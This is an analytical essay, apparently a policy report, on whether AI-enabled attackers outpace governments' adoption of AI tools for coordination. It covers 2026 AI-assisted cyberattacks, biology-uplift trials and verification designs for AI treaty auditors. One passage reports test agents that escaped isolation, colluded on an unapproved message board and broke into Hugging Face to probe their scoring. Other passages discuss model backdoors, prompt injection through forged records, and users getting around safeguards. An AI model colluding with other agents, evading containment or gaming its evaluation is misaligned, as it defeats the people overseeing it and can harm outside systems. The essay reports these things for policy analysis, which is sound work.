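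Their historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they organised and trained workers. A foreign ministry that bought an AI auditor might likewise see little benefit until it changed which records it collected and who could act on a warning.

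This last step is an extrapolation. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their evidence doesn't directly cover arms control. Their figures on ordinary use also mostly describe typical users. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. This is good evidence that most people were using it lightly, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long the keenest user took to adopt it.

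### Whether slow diffusion also slows attackers

If slow diffusion doubled everyone's lag, the average time to the first of 20 attacks would rise from 1.2 to 2.4 months, and the average time until both governments were ready would rise from 36 to 72 months. But the chance that coordination comes first would stay at 1 in 231. For even odds, attackers would have to take about 36 times as long as governments. If governments averaged two years, attackers would have to average about 71 years.

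Attackers also avoid some of the delays that institutions face. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the time people need to learn a tool from the time needed for legal and organisational changes, which often require collective action. They expect learning to be slow but fairly predictable, and find the pace of the other changes much harder to predict. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A lone attacker mostly has to learn the tool, while two rival governments also have to make legal and organisational changes, some of which require them to act together.

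Criminals can still be slow to adopt AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorted fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread into stages. In the stages it calls execution and extraction, AI first came up 18 and 27 months after the release of ChatGPT. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) likewise describes scepticism about AI in much of the cybercrime underground, which a simple picture of steadily spreading technology doesn't explain. Both works are evidence against the idea that every new capability reaches attackers immediately. But forum posts can miss people who use a tool without discussing it, and the earliest adopters may have the most reason to keep quiet. Established methods can also be very fast. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that attackers start scanning for a newly announced software flaw within minutes.

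Slow diffusion should delay some attackers much more than others. Someone who gets a single chance at a difficult attack needs a more reliable model than a thief with thousands of targets. A military cyber unit also has managers, budgets and security rules that can delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend defences outside the AI model, such as email filters and checks on people who order dangerous materials. In the timing model, such defences lengthen the attackers' lags or reduce the number who can succeed, and rivals don't have to agree on them. But organisations such as hospitals and power companies have to adopt these defences too, so slow diffusion among them could leave the fastest attacker with easier targets.

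### Whether AI can shorten the governments' lag

AI could do some of the work of adoption, such as drafting documents, testing software and comparing legal texts. Suppose a government's 24 months consist of 10 months of such work and 14 months of waiting for budgets, meetings and votes. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the total falls to 15 months, and even instant work would leave the 14 months of waiting. An attacker with 10 months of similar work and no waiting would finish in one month with the same help. Both save nine months, so the government is still 14 months behind.

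Forethought is more hopeful about sudden change. *The first type of transformative AI?* accepts that diffusion can cause real delays, but argues that people may adopt a technology quickly once it reaches a certain quality, and that some of the obvious obstacles can be avoided. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a tool that might help, an AI facilitator that interviews up to 300 people separately, maps their disagreements and proposes a decision. Forethought considers it fairly feasible with current technology. A ministry could use one to settle disputes among its own offices without a rival government's consent. But two governments that wanted an AI mediator to speed up their talks would first have to agree to use it, and the mediator couldn't shorten that step.

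People can also shorten the wait by changing the rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capability, but they treat a bottleneck as the starting point for analysis. If AI finds drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they ask how to speed up testing, perhaps by doing more of it on computers. For a treaty auditor, one could ask which approvals must be given in sequence and which a government could give in advance.

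*AI as Normal Technology* gives two examples of rules that sped up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. Each rule settled a question that users would otherwise have faced repeatedly. A rule on how much weight officials may give an AI auditor's findings could do the same for later agreements. The United States could adopt such a rule without China, but that would shorten only the American part of the adoption lag.

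## How quickly one attacker can turn a capability into harm

In the timing model, the fastest of 20 attackers succeeded after about five weeks, but that result depends on the model's assumption of an average lag of 24 months. The cyberattacks of 2026 are a better measure of how quickly attackers act. Biological weapons have no comparable record of recent attacks, so the best evidence comes from trials of what AI helps beginners do.

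### From access to execution

To turn a capability into harm, an attacker needs access to a model, intent, enough skill, the right materials, a way to test the plan and the means to carry it out. AI cuts the time needed for some of these far more than for others.

| Stage | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Minutes, if the model is public | Minutes, if the model is public |
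| Intention | AI changes little | AI changes little |
| Skill | AI can do much of the technical work | AI can explain the work, but hands still need practice |
| Materials | Mostly computers and software | Equipment and supplies that sellers may refuse to provide |
| Testing | Seconds or minutes, usually with a clear result | Days or weeks, often with an unclear result |
| Execution | Hours to break in, longer to do serious damage | Physical production and delivery, which AI barely speeds up |

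How quickly an attacker can turn a capability into harm depends partly on how quickly they can test it. A program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such clear signals well. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this point in September. An AI agent can fail a hundred times in an afternoon and adjust after each attempt, while someone whose laboratory experiment fails may lose a week and still not know why.

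Technical skill has already become less of a barrier in cybercrime. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to direct many tools and steps together, rather than technical skill. The sample covers only people Anthropic caught, so it leaves out anyone who ran a model on their own machines.

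### From a disclosed flaw to an attack

Attackers often start from a software flaw that has just become public. Mandiant (2024), Google's security company, calculated in *How Low Can You Go?* that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, found in *State of Exploitation 2026* that attackers had used about 29% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 on or before the day of official publication. Jones (2026), of the security company Darktrace, warns that exploitation often begins before defenders have any public notice of the flaw.

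Individual cases can be faster than the averages. Within days of the disclosure of React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software, Darktrace saw large-scale automated attacks. Attackers broke into one vulnerable cloud machine less than two minutes after it went online.

These figures leave out the many flaws that nobody exploits, so they are a poor guide to the danger from a typical flaw. They are still useful because harm depends on the fastest attacker. They don't measure adoption lag, though, because they start from the day a flaw becomes public. A gang that exploits new flaws within a day may have waited a year before trying AI.

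### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

An open-source program called Artex provides a more direct measure of the lag. It uses an existing language model to carry out most steps of a break-in with little human help. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release to July and the first malicious campaigns to August at the latest, so misuse began within two months. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August, which would make the lag shorter.

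Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, according to the FBI. Attackers used Artex to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised a backup service, exposing more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

Two months may understate the full lag, because Artex relies on models that already existed. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who says that older models work well enough for many attackers. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and the agent found and exploited a flaw after 90 minutes. If the older models were capable of this all along, attackers lacked good software for using them until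 one developer provided it to everybody.

He couldn't restore it afterwards. The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the total doesn't measure the number of attackers.

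On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Johnson, it found that attackers had become faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but that neither the attacks nor the weaknesses behind them were new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also said the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools also make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily spot them, although future tools may be stealthier.

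The NCSC's findings count against the idea that AI has created a new kind of weapon, but they don't weaken the argument about timing, because an attacker who can suddenly try every old weakness in every organisation doesn't need to find a new one.

The rise also took time to become visible. On 3 November British officials were still saying that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Official reports may therefore put the start of an attacker's activity weeks too late, and a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has begun.

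The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies reported 830 breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 303 reports in September, according to its *Recent Trends in Personal Data Leaks from Unauthorised Access* (2026). The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

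It is less clear how much of this increase came from AI. *Double Trouble* says only that people think AI helped with many of the breaches. One attack can also lead to several reports, because an attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies and, as the Personal Information Protection Commission notes, a company and its contractor may both report the same event. The Commission's counts are preliminary, and they leave out some industries, such as finance and telecommunications, whose companies report to other ministries.

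The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Skinner adds that officials blamed most of the recent American outages on technical problems, not attacks, so a count of disruptions would exaggerate what attackers did.

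Security companies describe a similar surge. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that a Reuters survey of 16 of them found breaches had risen by 30% to 100%, and that some firms were turning victims away. Not every firm agreed that the industry was struggling to keep up. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Israeli firm Sygnia reached capacity on 29 October.

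The surge in AI-powered attacks overloaded even ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment), according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). AI had made break-ins faster, but people apparently still had to do much of the work of turning one into a payment. ThreatRoundup also says that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

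### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human attacker involved. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

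Like OpenAI's models, those from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly using basic methods, according to Martin.

In these incidents, no person has to decide to cause harm, a stage that AI otherwise does little to shorten. They can also happen while a developer is still testing a model, before any outsider has access. Giving defenders a new model before the public, as *The Oracle's Gambit* proposes, would delay a criminal but would not prevent an accident in the developer's own tests. Better containment would prevent such accidents. The Hugging Face break-in fell well short of large-scale harm, and an agent trying to understand its score has no particular reason to cause a disaster, but it could still do harm as a side effect.

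### Criminals, states and terrorists

The autumn's thefts and outages were mostly too small to end the lag in adopting AI for dangerous uses. How much longer that lag lasts depends partly on what different attackers want.

Criminals adopt new tools quickly because each successful theft pays. They usually have little to gain from a catastrophe, which attracts police and armies and leaves victims unable to pay. They may contribute to large-scale harm mainly by accident, for example if an automated attack spreads further than they intended.

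States have more skill and more reason to attack a rival's power grid or hospitals. Even before the autumn, foreign governments were behind most of the UK's nationally significant cyber incidents, which numbered about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). But a state needs lawyers and commanders to approve an offensive operation, and its leaders have to consider retaliation. A directive President Obama signed in 2012 required presidential approval for American cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with rules that let him delegate more of these decisions. A state can therefore shorten the delay before it uses an offensive capability by changing an internal rule, without a rival's agreement.

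Approval may also take very little time. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The maker of the vulnerable software had published a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

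Terrorists are more likely than criminals to want mass harm, and they don't need a government's approval. They have usually lacked skill, but acquiring it is the stage of a cyberattack that AI shortens most. The NCSC expects that by 2027 AI-enabled tools will let a wider range of states and non-state groups break into systems. Greig names cybercriminals and states as the users of Artex so far.

The capability is still improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called the result a significant step up. The capability to attack well-defended targets may have arrived only in the last few weeks, which would help explain why the autumn's attacks relied on old weaknesses.

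A single attacker can turn a new cyber capability into harm quickly, but not immediately. Criminals take weeks to misuse a new tool, and WannaCry is evidence that large-scale disruption can follow the release of a powerful tool within a month or so, even without AI. No attacker has yet used current AI models to cause harm on a clearly larger scale than that, so the delay before catastrophic use is unknown. Such an attack could happen tomorrow, or it may never happen because nobody able to carry it out chooses to try.

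### Biological weapons

A biological attack requires physical work that a chatbot can't do. Two randomised studies from 2026 show how much difference this makes.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some could use AI models, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The researchers also had results from experts using the internet on four of the sets, and the beginners with AI did better than the experts on three. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

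In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a real laboratory with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Their tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus. Between June and August 2025, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

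AI may still have helped people in the trial. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. So few people completed the core tasks that the researchers could have detected only a very large effect there.

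Knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle for most of these beginners. A person can carry out a correct instruction badly, and biological materials take time to grow however good the advice is. An AI model that receives only what a beginner types may have no information about the mistake that ruined the experiment. Even someone who completed every task in the trial would be far from having a weapon, because an attacker would also have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, produce enough of it and spread it without being stopped or infected.

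History also suggests that money and education don't remove these obstacles. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) describes a Japanese cult that had both and spent years trying to make biological weapons. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, but in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the laboratory trial. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable and may be better at diagnosing failed experiments from photographs or video. The trial also tested beginners. A trained biologist already has the practical skills and might need only the knowledge, which is where AI helped most in the computer-based study. Far fewer people have that training than can download a hacking tool, but one of them could be enough to cause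 the harm.

States face fewer practical obstacles than either group. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, long before AI could have helped. AI probably saves some research time for a state with experienced scientists, but whether to build and use a weapon that could infect its own people remains a political decision. A small terrorist group has more to gain from AI, but it is much further from being able to build such a weapon.

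The lag for biological harm is therefore likely to be much longer than for cyber harm, and most would-be attackers may never succeed. This could greatly affect whether coordination or an attack comes first. Suppose that in the timing model only two people are willing and able to attempt a biological attack, and that each needs at least two years of physical work before the random wait begins. If the capability dates coincide and two governments each take 24 months on average, coordination comes first 58% of the time, compared with 17% without the two-year minimum. AI that shortened the laboratory work would reduce the governments' chances of coordinating first, while suppliers who refused dangerous orders would improve them.

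## What rivals must be able to check before both rely on an AI tool

In the timing model, a government's lag starts on the capability date for coordinating AI. When rivals share a tool, that date comes only once the tool works well and each side can check that it does. If Beijing suspects that an otherwise excellent AI auditor leaks secrets to Washington, neither government can use it.

### An AI auditor

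Forethought's 2026 design sketches describe an auditor that two organisations hire together. Suppose State A has agreed to stop making a certain missile and has to satisfy State B that it has stopped. The audit would go like this:

1. The two states agree which questions the auditor will answer, such as whether A's factories have made any of the missiles since January.
2. A gives the auditor confidential access to its records, including purchase orders, payrolls and test logs.
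3. The auditor reads the records, forms hypotheses about what they show, and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
4. It writes a report for both states. The report answers the agreed questions and rates how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to distort its conclusions.
5. The operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

B gets the answers without ever seeing A's records. If the agreement limits both states, another audit runs in the opposite direction.

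Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, why an AI might be a better auditor than a person or an ordinary program. A program runs only the tests someone thought of in advance. A human inspector can follow up a suspicious result, but will remember any secrets learned in the process. An AI auditor could follow up the result and then have its memory wiped. They add that nobody knows when AI will be capable and reliable enough to do this.

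*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) also argues against relying on cryptography alone. Cryptographic methods let people who distrust each other compute a joint result without revealing their data, but there are many problems they can't solve. A capable model could act as the trusted third party instead, provided it keeps nothing between sessions and strict limits apply to what can leave its environment.

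According to Forethought, the main technical difficulty is that the most useful versions need to be extremely reliable. Suppose 5% of audited states are cheating, and the auditor catches 90% of the cheats but wrongly accuses 5% of the honest states. In 1,000 audits, it would make 45 correct accusations and about 48 false ones, so slightly more than half of its accusations would be wrong. If it wrongly accused only 0.5% of honest states, about 90% of its accusations would be right.

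These numbers apply only if the records are real. A state that wanted to cheat could fabricate convincing records. One of the first projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to detect whether it is working in a counterfeit environment. Forethought expects early customers to have less at stake than the parties to a missile treaty, such as companies that want to show investors they are solvent without handing over their accounts.

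### An AI mediator

In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, each state has its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents, asks officials about their priorities and works out a strategy. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral mediator, which can receive private information from each side without passing it on. The mediator looks for terms that both sides would like, and the delegates take its proposals back to their officials, who decide.

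Suppose A would accept inspections if B dismantled a radar station, and B would agree to that trade, but neither wants to look weak by offering it first. A mediator with access to both positions can propose it.

A state may still do better by lying to the mediator. If A could accept ten inspections a year but says it can accept only four, it may get a deal with four, or lose the deal because B insists on six. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can remove this temptation completely without giving up many good deals, so Forethought aims for a design in which lying rarely benefits a state.

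AI models can be sycophantic, so an AI delegate might negotiate a deal that pleases a minister today rather than one that serves the country. Forethought calls this problem unsolved, but thinks people can already experiment with current models and that these may soon improve on some human negotiations.

Confidentiality is the main worry with a mediator, because officials can turn down a bad proposal but can't take back a leaked secret. An auditor must both keep secrets and reach correct findings.

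Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses. One reason to expect this is that companies make money by closing deals faster. Confidential monitoring has the further disadvantage that it may need a large investment up front, and its benefits spread so widely that no single customer has much reason to pay for it. Forethought therefore thinks governments and philanthropists will have to fund some of the work.

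### Certification and authentication

Arms control engineers already know this problem from nuclear inspections. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how the warhead works. The host country uses *certification* to confirm that the measuring device reveals only what the two sides agreed to share, and the inspecting country uses *authentication* to confirm that the device's readings are true. Brotz (2019), in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, describes both tasks as making sure that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

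It is fairly easy to build an arms-control measurement system that the inspector can trust, or one that protects the host's secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains why it is hard to do both. A barrier that hides the measurements from the inspector protects the host's secrets but also hides the evidence. One compromise is to reveal only whether a measurement passes an agreed threshold, such as a minimum amount of nuclear material. But both countries will still want to be the last to examine the device in private.

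To get around this, MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two countries develop the device together and that the host then certify several copies. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine however they like. Before the inspection, the two countries jointly test the copy that will be used.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors take one home, where they can recognise whether it is rigged. A host that rigs one copy has a 10% chance of getting away with it and a 10% chance of being caught. If it rigs five, those chances rise to 28% and 50%.

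*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes another way to divide the work. The host supplies the hardware for the part of the device that handles secrets, and the inspectors supply the program that runs on that hardware.

American working groups took up these questions in 1999 and 2000, and *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* describes giving both sides the same level of assurance as a continuing challenge. Slow adoption alone doesn't explain the long delay, since engineers were still looking for a device that both sides could accept. MacArthur and colleagues note that either party can veto a design, so both must agree on a shared device before any government considers buying it.

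### Why an AI model is harder to trust than a radiation detector

*Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), presented at a joint US-Chinese meeting in Beijing, stressed that certification and authentication apply to the whole system, not only its hardware. For an AI auditor, the system includes a model whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

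Brotz distinguishes two ways of checking software. An exact comparison tests whether a file matches a trusted copy bit for bit. This is easy and leaves little doubt. A functional comparison tests whether something does everything it should and nothing more, which leaves more doubt and often requires tools that don't exist yet. Two governments could easily confirm that they have the same model, but they would struggle to confirm that it is honest. Choosing a copy at random would help them find a rigged computer but not a rigged model, because every copy of the model would have the same hidden flaw.

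Before relying on a model, rivals would want to know who trained it and on what data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) finds that people can't yet verify that a trained model is what its producer claims. Training has no single correct result to compare the model with, so the best available evidence is a signed record of how the training went. But someone who breaks into the training system can poison the model and still produce a valid record.

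The rivals would also need to know what the hardware is running. A feature called secure boot is supposed to make a chip start only with approved system software, but such protections have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Opening up the chip isn't a good alternative because, according to Harack and colleagues, the methods that might reveal an advanced chip's entire structure would destroy it.

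Even a trustworthy model on a trustworthy machine depends on records that the host supplies. The host could forge them or hide instructions in them for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. Giving the host the full model to certify can make this easier, because the host can practise on its own copy until it finds false records that pass. Harack similarly warns that a party that knows a test's questions in advance can prepare an AI system that passes the test but defeats its purpose. Showing the host everything therefore helps with certification but makes authentication harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties vet some details openly and keep others confidential.

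The model might also favour the country that made it. Officials could look for crude bias by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in the countries' names, but this wouldn't reveal a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase. Forethought says that full AI arbitration would need more fairness and neutrality than anyone can achieve today.

One possible remedy is for each state to supply a model and for both models to process the same records in the same sealed facility. This would expose a bias that only one model has, but the states would have to decide what to do when the results differ. If an accusation requires both models to flag the same state, each state can protect itself by supplying a model that never flags it. If one model is enough, each state can accuse the other whenever it likes. A human panel could settle the disagreements, but its members would have to see some of the secret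 records.

### Six layers of verification

Much of the equipment that rivals could use to answer these questions comes from research on how to inspect AI itself. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to study how states could verify compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres were hidden.

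They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle do all of this.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they run | Some features are common, but current versions are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
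| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers compare them with the declared work | Needs research and probably separate secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Could start soon, but a small, loyal team might keep a secret |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
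| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already exists, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Those layers would also be hard to install. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and accurate monitoring from outside the chips might need a separate device for every chip. The human layers could get weaker as AI takes over more of the work, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. For GPT-4, OpenAI listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff.

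An AI auditor that reads missile factory records needs far less than this, because it can run in one building. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" in which the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected side controls the outer room, limits what data can leave and checks people on their way out. The jointly overseen data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could serve the same purpose. Both groups treat such a facility as still to be developed, but developing one would be a much smaller project than monitoring every large data centre in two countries.

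A secure building also wouldn't show that the model inside gives correct and impartial answers. That would require separate research and testing.

### When the technology might be ready

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 what states could verify immediately and after five years of serious effort. They thought states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared goal. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". They thought engineers might build and install verification devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years.

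This picture is more hopeful than RAND's, but the two mostly agree about the facts. Both describe the technology as plausible and conclude that states could not rely on it today for strict limits on AI. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to what a determined effort could achieve.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. It estimates that those would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

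Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway that records cryptographic commitments, in effect digital fingerprints, of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors can later have the data behind some of the fingerprints checked in a separate secure facility. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

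The design uses passive optical splitters to copy the light in a cable, so the operator can check for itself that only the agreed fingerprints reach the inspectors. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They leave other parts of the system to future work, including guards against hidden communication equipment and a way to replay the computations exactly.

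Work on analogue sensors is at an earlier stage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that even a tamper-proof meter can't confirm that the declared work took place. Researchers are still taking basic measurements, such as those from an NVIDIA H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

Working devices might still not be enough for agreements that limit AI itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that inspectors could keep control of monitored sites even as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. The search for hidden sites would fail first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. An auditor that checks a missile ban doesn't have to find hidden data centres, although hidden missile factories would defeat it in the same way.

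### Whether capability or adoption is the obstacle

Coordinating AI isn't yet capable enough for high-stakes agreements between rivals. Nobody has built the auditor that governments would need, so the present delay isn't an adoption lag. This counts against the claim that adoption lag alone decides the order, and against the premise that dangerous and coordinating capabilities arrive at about the same time. But it makes it more likely that harm comes first.

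Suppose the dangerous capability arrives now and a trustworthy auditor takes three years to build. On the earlier averages, two governments would then take 36 months to adopt it, while the fastest of 20 attackers would strike 1.2 months from now. Coordination would come about 71 months after the first attack. If the auditor were ready today or the governments adopted it instantly, but not both, coordination would still come about 35 months after the first attack.

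A defender of the original argument could reply that the technology is missing because so few people have asked for it. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for related hardware. They found that most of the problems on their list were getting little or no attention. Harack and colleagues likewise say that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will. If a few years of serious funding would produce a usable system, governments' lack of interest is delaying the technology as well as its adoption.

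This reply is right about the devices that record and protect data, since the main designs use fairly mature technology. It is less convincing about the AI model. AI companies already spend heavily on making models reliable and hard to manipulate, because their customers want this too. They still haven't solved the problem, and more interest from foreign ministries wouldn't necessarily produce an unbiased auditor sooner.

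### Starting with low stakes

Rivals could start using an imperfect AI tool for tasks where a leak would do little damage and people could check any finding themselves. It could summarise public negotiating texts, for example, or check records that both governments would be willing to show each other. If confidential computing is good enough for commercial models, as Harack thinks, some of these uses may already be possible, which would leave adoption as the obstacle.

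How good a tool has to be also depends on how officials use it. In the earlier example, more than half of the auditor's accusations were false. That would be disastrous if each accusation led to sanctions, but tolerable if each led only to a private request for an explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and, if necessary, partial penalties. Forethought proposes running an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary arbitration that still decides the case, so that people can compare the results before they rely on the AI.

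Ansari argues that hardware for AI treaties only needs to make tampering evident, not impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, takes the same approach. A state that expects inspectors to notice tampering has a reason not to try it.

An AI auditor's good performance on fishing records is weak evidence that it could protect missile records. Over three years without trouble, officials learn how to use it and engineers fix ordinary faults. But a spy agency that has found a way into it may keep that access secret until the auditor handles something more valuable. Attacks by skilled testers provide better evidence, and Baker and colleagues recommend them as the step between pilot projects and wide production. Rivals that run these tests together could also learn whether each accepts the other's evidence.

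Even so, governments could use the years of development to train staff and agree on the format of their records, which would shorten their adoption lag.

### Tools that help people collude

Companies that secretly fix prices have much the same problem as rival states. Each is tempted to cheat, and proving that it hasn't would mean showing its sales records to its competitors. A confidential AI auditor could read every company's invoices, report only which had undercut the agreed price, and then delete the data. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses of such tools, and worries that AI companies could collude against the rest of society.

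Conspirators might adopt the tools sooner than governments because they don't have procurement rules or legislatures to slow them down. The tools could also weaken the protection that comes from attackers needing accomplices. In the earlier example of 100 would-be attackers who each need three helpers, suppose AI monitoring raised each helper's chance of joining and staying loyal from 50% to 80%. The chance of at least one attack would rise from about 12% to about 40%.

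Criminals also have to trust their tools, and they have no inspectors to help them. Criminal gangs around the world relied on Anom, an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly ran, and in 2021 police arrested more than 800 people as a result. A gang that uses an AI mediator can't be sure that the police don't run it, so an anonymous service may appeal mainly to careless or desperate conspirators.

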